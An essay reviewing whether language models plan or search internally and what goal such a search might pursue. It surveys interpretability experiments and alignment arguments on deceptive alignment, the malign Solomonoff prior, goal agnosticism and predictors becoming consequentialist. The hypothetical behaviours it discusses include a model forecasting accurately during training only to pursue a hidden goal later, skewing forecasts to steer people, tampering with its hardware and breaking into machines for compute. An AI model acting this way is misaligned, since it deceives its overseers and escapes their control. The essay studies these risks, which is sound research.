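A better test would raise the activation of "habit" in small steps while leaving "rabbit" unchanged. If the two words compete, the line should switch to ending in "habit" once "habit" becomes more active than "rabbit". Researchers could also test whether the model evaluates how a line would lead to each word by making the most active word hard to fit, for instance by limiting the line to three syllables. A model that searches would then switch to a word that fits, while one that relies on association would keep the original word.

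To predict "an", a good predictor should add up the probabilities of all the nouns that need it. Hanna and Ameisen's prompts each pointed to one noun, so they show that a model can prepare for a likely word, but not that it adds up the probabilities of several. Prompts with two equally likely answers, one that takes "a" and one that takes "an", would distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Choosing from a memorised list

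An informal experiment from the time of GPT-4-turbo tested comparison more directly. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, and observed only their answers. Each model received a list such as this one:

- A: position 2 in [3, 2, 1]
- B: position 0 in [2, 1, 3]
- C: position 1 in [2, 3, 1]

Positions count from zero, so the values are 1, 2 and 3, and the right answer is C. The model had to find the value of each item and choose the highest. In one version, it could explain its reasoning before answering. In another, it read the instructions, then the list, and answered with a single letter. In the third, the list came first, so the model read all the items before it was told what to calculate.

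Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't, GPT-3.5-turbo failed whether the instructions came first or last. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, but could not choose from memory when they came last.

The experimenter's explanation is a version of the objection about separate copies of a loop. When the instructions come first, the model can calculate each item's value at that item's position, using the same weights every time. The final position then only has to find the highest value. When the list comes first, the model must do nearly all the work in the last few positions. To evaluate three items in parallel at one position, it would need three copies of the circuit that finds a value. The experimenter concluded that transformers trained by current methods seem biased against parallel search from memory, and that strong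 search is more likely to appear first in written reasoning.

The results support this only weakly. GPT-4-turbo did almost as badly at calculating a single value when the instructions came last, so it may have failed at evaluation, before reaching the comparison. The experimenter did the experiment in a day and hardly tuned the prompts. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Couplets partly avoid the difficulty because each candidate word already has its own features. A network can therefore score "rabbit" and "habit" by association at the same position, without a separate copy of a complicated procedure for each. To score them by the lines that could lead to them, it would need such copies, or positions at which to work through each line. This is a reason to expect transformers to retrieve good candidates at the newline more readily than they search among whole lines.

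### Separate mechanisms for separate tasks

John Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search implies that one mechanism would serve many tasks. Evidence from language models so far suggests otherwise. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to choose an article and to complete a couplet. In Gemma 2, the heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, where another head seems more important. The mechanisms are still broadly similar, in that features for a later word activate features that prepare for it.

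Hanna and Ameisen expect a model to learn each kind of planning when it is common enough, and lowers the loss enough, to justify the capacity it uses. On this view, larger models plan more because they have room for more of these separate mechanisms, not because a general search has displaced them.

Lindsey and colleagues found another case of two solutions existing together. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first represents Texas and then uses it to find Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California's, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model also has a shortcut that leads from Dallas towards Austin without the intermediate step. This shortcut has remained even though the two-step method is more general.

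### Larger and newer models

As of October 2026, Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and it was Anthropic's lightweight model when it was released. The open models in the other studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen use transcoders only on models of up to 14 billion. They note that transcoder work on open models above 8 billion is rare because few large models have transcoders. Most measures of planning in these studies rise with model size, so a weak result in a small model is little evidence about the strongest current models.

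Some newer evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic presented in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The research mainly concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some results for Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the activations that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later. They used these directions to identify which words a model was ready to write.

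When Sonnet 4.5 was told to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was prominent in its activations just before the answer. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" in the activations changed the answer to "rugby". Across 14 categories, the substituted word reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. The ranking of candidates in the activations also tended to match their ranking in the output, more closely in later layers.

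These models therefore hold several ranked candidates at once. This is weak evidence of search, because any predictor does the same just before it produces a word.

Another experiment is more relevant to how much a model can calculate in advance. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" was active in the middle layers, "seven" in later ones, and the rest of the word in the final layers. The model had carried out two steps in order, within one forward pass, on a problem unrelated to the token it was about to write. In tests of this kind, the intended word or number tended to appear more often in larger models.

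A search for a rhyme or a route would need similar intermediate results, but for several alternatives at once. Running the couplet tests on these models would show whether they also prepare further ahead than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and whether a candidate's score changes when only the path to it becomes harder.

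## What goal a search inside a predictor would pursue

A search needs a criterion for choosing among options, and training a network to predict does not determine that criterion. The transformers that fit regression problems had an inner objective close to their training objective, since both measured prediction errors. A search inside a language model could have an objective very different from its training objective, because the model has to represent many people with their own goals. Researchers have not yet found a full search in a language model, so the debate about its goal is mostly about what training would favour.

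### Three searches behind one forecast

Suppose a predictor reads the records of Anna's chess games. In the current position she can sacrifice a bishop, capture a rook or retreat. Players like Anna sacrifice in 70% of such positions, capture in 20% and retreat in 10%, so the predictor's loss is lowest if it gives those probabilities. At least three kinds of search could produce them.

If a search is used for prediction, it scores candidates by how much they help the forecast. For example, it might compare explanations of Anna's play, such as that she always attacks or that she is short of time, by how well each fits her earlier moves.

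A simulated search scores options by the goal of the person or character the network is predicting. If the network is predicting a game player called Anna, the search tries out her possible moves and rates them as she would, and the rest of the network uses the result to estimate what she will play. If Anna were trying to lose to a child, the search would look for bad moves.

An independent search has a goal of its own, such as making Anna's rival Boris win tournaments. It forecasts accurately during training only to stop gradient descent from changing the weights that encode this goal. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment in 2019.

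| Search | Scores options by | Forecast once Anna's coach relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| For prediction | Accuracy of the forecast | Still 70%, 20% and 10% |
| Simulated | What Anna wants from the game | Still 70%, 20% and 10% |
| Independent | Boris's results | False when that would help Boris most |

The independent search is a consequentialist, meaning it chooses actions for their expected consequences, including those beyond the chess game. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a chess move that wins a game and then a tournament, with the prize money paying for a hired car to fetch milk. A search that simulates Anna's thinking about the position can stop at the end of the game.

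A network might need the same planning machinery to predict a planner as to pursue a goal of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate people's means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do it. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a reasoning procedure also needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. When a network uses the procedure to predict a chess player, the actions are chess moves. To affect the world, the procedure would have to treat the network's own outputs as its actions, and predicting the player never requires that.

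### Solomonoff induction

Some of the debate concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. Solomonoff induction considers every possible computer program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It discards the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far and lets the rest vote on what comes next. If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, then

P(next item is y) = M(xy) / M(x)

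Suppose only three programs fit all of Anna's moves so far. One is 1,000 bits long and predicts a sacrifice, while the others are 1,002 and 1,003 bits long and predict a capture. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the probability of a sacrifice is 8/11, or about 73%.

The program lengths depend on the choice of programming language, and no computer can carry out the full calculation. But if a 1,000-bit program produces the data, Solomonoff induction's total loss never exceeds 1,000 bits, however much data there is. This guarantee doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and a single error could matter a great deal.

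### Short programs that contain reasoners

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the programs with the most weight might make such errors on purpose. He starts from the fact that a program can simulate a whole universe. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), points out that the rules of a universe can be very short. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules about which squares of a grid are "alive" produce very complex patterns. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe.

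These beings might work out that people elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could then arrange for their own universe to output the data those people are predicting. The program that simulates them keeps its weight as long as its output is accurate, and they can later change the output to influence a decision.

For example, the beings might reproduce all of Anna's games correctly. Then a government asks the same predictor a harder question, similar to one in *Some problems with making induction benign*, about what Anna would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. The beings output a text that serves their own ends. If their program has three times the weight of the honest one, the predictor gives their text a probability of 75%.

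Whether it has that much weight depends on its length. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it to find the records of Anna's moves. Suppose the laws take 400 bits and the location takes 300, for a total of 700. The other program has to specify a universe with intelligent beings and where to read their output, which might take 300 bits. It also has to single out Anna's games from everything else the beings might output. If they concentrate on data that people use for important decisions, this might take only 350 bits, for a total of 650. The beings' program would then have 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the honest one.

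Cohen and Hutter's main objection is that a third program would be shorter still. It draws data directly from the same distribution of important worlds, without simulating beings to choose them. Like the beings' program, it needs 350 bits to single out Anna's games, but it replaces the 300 bits for the beings with a definition of "important". The beings' program is therefore shorter only if specifying beings who look for important data takes fewer bits than defining importance, which Cohen and Hutter think is very unlikely. A defender of Christiano's argument expected the opposite, because a direct definition would have to pick out data on which people make important predictions using this same method. Nobody knows how to calculate either length.

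They also object that the beings would have to care about a plan whose success they could never verify. And if the beings' program were the best explanation, we should conclude that something similar is producing our own experiences.

### Objections about computation

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also points out that no program can compute Solomonoff induction, so beings inside a program cannot use it or simulate anyone who does. They could still target a computable approximation, which is all that people could use. But an approximation that people could run might exclude the beings. For example, a comment in a 2025 discussion of the argument describes one that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and simulating a universe until intelligent life evolves would exceed any realistic time limit.

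The discussion followed Cole Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), which took the argument more seriously than he had before. Solomonoff induction does not treat itself as a computation running inside the universe it predicts. Wyeth regards this as a mistake, because anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it, and he thinks the mistake might give the beings a way to exploit it. He still has many reservations. The same comment suggests that the problem may lie more in how people act on the predictions than in the predictions themselves, since people could refuse to do what the beings want.

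### From every program to one network

Christiano is unsure whether the argument applies to the AI systems that people will build. Solomonoff induction gives every program its weight from the start, so a dangerous program only has to exist and be short. Gradient descent adjusts a single network in small steps, so it has to build anything dangerous through those steps. Also, no forward pass could simulate the evolution of life.

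But a network could represent the hypothesis that its data comes from simulators without simulating them in detail. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe a predictor by the "camera" it tracks, meaning whatever connects the world to the data it predicts. For Anna's games, the camera might be the website that publishes them. The simplest predictor may be a general inductor, which considers every process that could have produced its data, including simulations. A network would need some built-in preference for physical sources to avoid giving weight to simulated ones.

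So a weaker form of the malign-prior argument could apply to a capable network. The network would have to represent the possibility of such simulators and give it enough weight to change a forecast, and a preference for short programs alone doesn't ensure either.

### Goal agnosticism

The forum user porby argues that predictive training tends to leave a model without goals about the world, and calls this property goal agnosticism. A goal-agnostic model can still produce goal-directed text. If it continues one of Anna's games, its moves will be directed at winning because Anna plays to win. The model itself would have a goal only if it altered its probabilities to bring about some outcome.

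*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby's proposal for AI systems that people can correct and shut down, explains why training should remove such alterations. Suppose the predictor raises the probability of a sacrifice from 70% to 90% and gives the other moves 5% each, to encourage Anna to sacrifice more often. This raises its average loss at that position by 0.17. If Anna then sacrifices every time, the loss at each later position could fall by 0.80. But the training data are fixed, so gradient descent responds only to the 0.17 increase, as with the runs of "jrzxd" in the GPT-3 debate.

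Variety in the data strengthens the argument. In antichess, players try to lose their pieces. A predictor trained on both chess and antichess would make worse forecasts if it applied a preference for losing pieces to chess. The more kinds of agents it has to predict, the fewer preferences it can apply to all of them without making errors.

The argument does not cover forecasts that affect the outcome they predict. If Anna reads the forecast and always follows it, "sacrifice, 100%" and "capture, 100%" are both perfectly accurate, so accuracy does not determine which the predictor should give. Training on old games includes no such cases, so it gives the network no incentive to exploit them, but it also does not determine how the network would handle them. In porby's view, letting a model influence its own training data makes things less predictable.

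Search itself doesn't worry porby much. Some form of mesa-optimisation seems "virtually inevitable" to porby, but porby thinks one with a harmful goal would be hard to produce, because any early attempt to act on the goal would show up as a prediction error. To check for such a goal, porby suggests cutting records in half and having the model complete them. If its versions of Anna's games consistently contained more sacrifices than the real ones, the model might be steering towards sacrifices. This test can't cover every possible goal, and a model that deceived only after training would pass it.

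### Effects inside and outside the computation

A search used for prediction could become dangerous if it started to consider effects outside the network. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that predicting well requires deciding what to think about, and that these decisions serve the goal of accuracy. He also argued that a capable enough system would infer that controlling the world helps with almost any goal.

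Cohen and Hutter reply that the part of a network that makes these decisions, which they call a subagent, needs only a simple model of their effects. In the chess predictor, it might decide whether to examine Anna's king or her past games. It would only have to model how this choice changes the forecast, which is finished when the computation ends. A model in which the same choice affects a tournament would need extra detail about how computations change the outside world, an effect the subagent has never observed. Cohen and Hutter accept that the network contains a lot of information about the world, but argue that to choose between actions, the subagent also has to represent what would follow from actions it does not take.

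One alignment researcher made a similar distinction between effects within an algorithm and effects that pass through the outside world. He expected predictors to contain mesa-optimisers that choose among ways of processing data. He was not concerned if these used a slightly wrong criterion, because the result would be bad forecasts, which more training would correct.

He added that the usual way of calculating gradients gives some protection against tampering. If a computation disturbed the computer's memory and made the recorded loss too low, the gradient would still come from the formula for the loss rather than the corrupted record, so gradient-based training would not systematically strengthen that computation. Training by trial and error would strengthen it, because that method keeps whatever appears to lower the loss.

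A critic replied that deception could appear even if training didn't reward it directly, since a deceptive model might be the simplest one that performs well. The researcher thought this plausible for a robot that has to plan in the real world anyway. A predictor doesn't have to, so a version that can't plan this way should be simpler. The critic answered that real-world planning may require little beyond abilities a predictor does need, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on how much extra machinery planning needs. If planning needs a lot, predictors should usually lack the ability, but if predicting people already requires most of that machinery, only the predictor's goal has to change.

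### Why a predictor might become consequentialist

Langosco's *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* examines several ways to make a predictor safe and looks for a problem with each. A system that literally maximised accuracy might seize control of its camera and feed itself a blank picture forever. One remedy is to make the system care only about the current question and predict what would happen if it gave no forecast, but it might still improve its score by tampering with the computer it runs on.

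The next remedy is to train on fixed data, where neither manipulation nor tampering is ever rewarded. Langosco doubts that this is enough for a very general system. Long before it could tamper with anything, such a system would make thousands of decisions a second about what to attend to and when to stop thinking, and training would have made all of them serve accuracy. If it then became able to get more computing power by breaking into other machines, Langosco expects by default, though not with certainty, that it would generalise by using that ability to predict more accurately too.

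One commenter objected that training penalises forecasts that sacrifice accuracy for influence. Let L_m(μ) be the average loss of predictor μ on data gathered while people were using predictor m. Gradient descent improves μ while m, and therefore the data, stay fixed. A predictor that manipulated people would do well on L_μ(μ), where its own forecasts affect the data, but training never differentiates through that effect.

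Langosco answered that a capable consequentialist would avoid the penalty by forecasting accurately until training ended. The commenter replied that a network could just as well be accurate in training and then crash, or show a picture of a paperclip, and that nobody expects this. Gradient descent would have to pass through less capable consequentialists that sometimes mistook training for real use. In the chess example, suppose the independent search gives a false forecast of 10% for the sacrifice, 80% for the capture and 10% for the retreat. Each such mistake raises the average loss on that position by about 1.08, so gradient descent would have something to correct even if the mistake occurred in only one in a hundred positions.

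### Telling a predictor from a deceptive agent

*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares a model that aims to predict with a deceptive one by how many bits each needs beyond the good world model both must have. Most goals that developers might want, such as satisfying human preferences, take many bits to specify. A deceptive model can do without those bits by having some simple goal and working out during training what its developers want. The goal of predicting data is already simple, so deception saves far fewer bits in a predictor than in a model meant to have a more complex goal.

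But the predictor also has to specify its camera. If the website misprints Anna's move, the predictor has to forecast the misprint, not the move. It also has to generalise to data that nobody has collected yet. A deceptive model can work out at run time which interpretation best serves its goal, but it too needs a camera, to track how well its goal is being achieved. For the search that favours Boris, the camera would track his tournament results. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that the likelihood of deception depends mainly on which camera is simpler to specify, and suggests collecting data as simply as possible.

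Two other considerations favour the honest predictor. To deceive, a model must understand its own situation, and predicting text gives it little reason to at first. Ordinary next-token training also doesn't reward long-term goals. But knowing how its data were collected, or how AI systems work, would eventually help a model predict text about them. And if someone asks what Anna would have played in a tournament that never happened, nobody can check the forecast directly, so a deceptive model could answer falsely with less risk of being caught.

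### Whether training can remove a goal that never shows

Cohen and Hutter disagree with the usual defence of deceptive alignment, which is that gradient descent cannot penalise an independent goal while the network's outputs stay the same. They divide a deceptive network into a part that computes the honest forecast and a subagent that decides whether to pass it on. During training, the subagent always has to approve the forecast, which "a rock could do". They therefore think gradient descent would replace the subagent with something that always approves, or reuse its weights to improve the forecast.

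A simple version shows when gradient descent would do this. Let s be the share of the honest forecast in the output. If the honest forecast gives Anna's actual move a probability of a and the false one gives it b, the output is

p = sa + (1 − s)b

and the derivative of the loss −ln p with respect to s is −(a − b)/p. Suppose s = 1, the honest forecast is the correct 70%, 20% and 10%, and the false one is again 10%, 80% and 10%. The derivative is −0.6/0.7 when Anna sacrifices, +0.6/0.2 when she captures and zero when she retreats. Its average is

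0.7 × (−0.6/0.7) + 0.2 × (0.6/0.2) = 0

The average gradient therefore doesn't change the subagent if the honest forecast is perfect and the network always outputs it. This supports the defence of deceptive alignment, but only under conditions that real networks don't meet. Real forecasts are imperfect, so the subagent's weights could usually be used to improve them. Weight decay also shrinks weights that don't lower the loss. As a precedent, the modular-addition networks lost their general solution during further training.

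The capacity argument is strongest against a large planner that does nothing else. It is weaker if the independent search reuses the weights that simulate Anna, since training the model to predict her maintains those weights. Only the goal and the rule for when to deceive would then need extra capacity, and they might not need much. Cohen and Hutter expect some pressure even on shared weights. They compare the case to a network that can identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings, but loses the second ability if it is later trained only on pictures. They acknowledge that their argument depends on the architecture and isn't decisive.

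If training can't remove an independent goal, that would explain how the goal survives but not how it arises. The gate still has to form, and unless it works almost perfectly from the start, the model's predictions will be less accurate while the gate improves. A half-built route search poses the same difficulty, but here even the finished search brings no gain in prediction to reward the intermediate steps.

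### Simplicity, memory and further training

The two sides make different assumptions about simplicity, memory and further training.

| | If predictors stay without independent goals | If they can acquire them |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Accuracy is a simple goal, and modelling outside effects takes extra bits | Another goal may be as simple, and predicting people already requires planning |
| Memory between predictions | The computation ends with the forecast, so later events don't matter to it | The weights can hold a goal that refers to later events |
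| Training beyond prediction | None, or training that only selects among things the model can already predict | Rewards can turn simulated planning into the model's own |

A deceptive model would need to care about what happens after the present computation, and to recognise from the input alone whether training was over. Cohen and Hutter see no reason for a subagent to assume that its world continues past the next change to the weights. The model wouldn't need to remember earlier forecasts, since the same weights would supply its goal in every forward pass. A model that wrote long texts would have more opportunity to carry out a plan, because it could read its earlier output.

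Further training matters most for present assistants, because developers rarely release them as pure predictors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The result may still be a predictor, but of a narrower range of text, such as what a helpful person would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and describes it as plausible but uncertain.

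Suppose that, after learning to predict Anna, the network is rewarded for every game its moves win. At first it might predict the moves Anna makes when she plays her best. Training could then discard everything in its model of Anna except her search for winning moves, and connect this search directly to the output. The simulated search would then have become the network's own, without any need for deception during predictive training.

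Cohen and Hutter treat such training as more dangerous than prediction, and so does porby, who suggests instead labelling the training text by quality and having the model predict text with a "good" label. For Anna's games, the label could be playing strength, so the model would predict a stronger player without being rewarded for winning. This keeps the predictive loss, but a label for very strong play would still require the network to predict a very strong planner.
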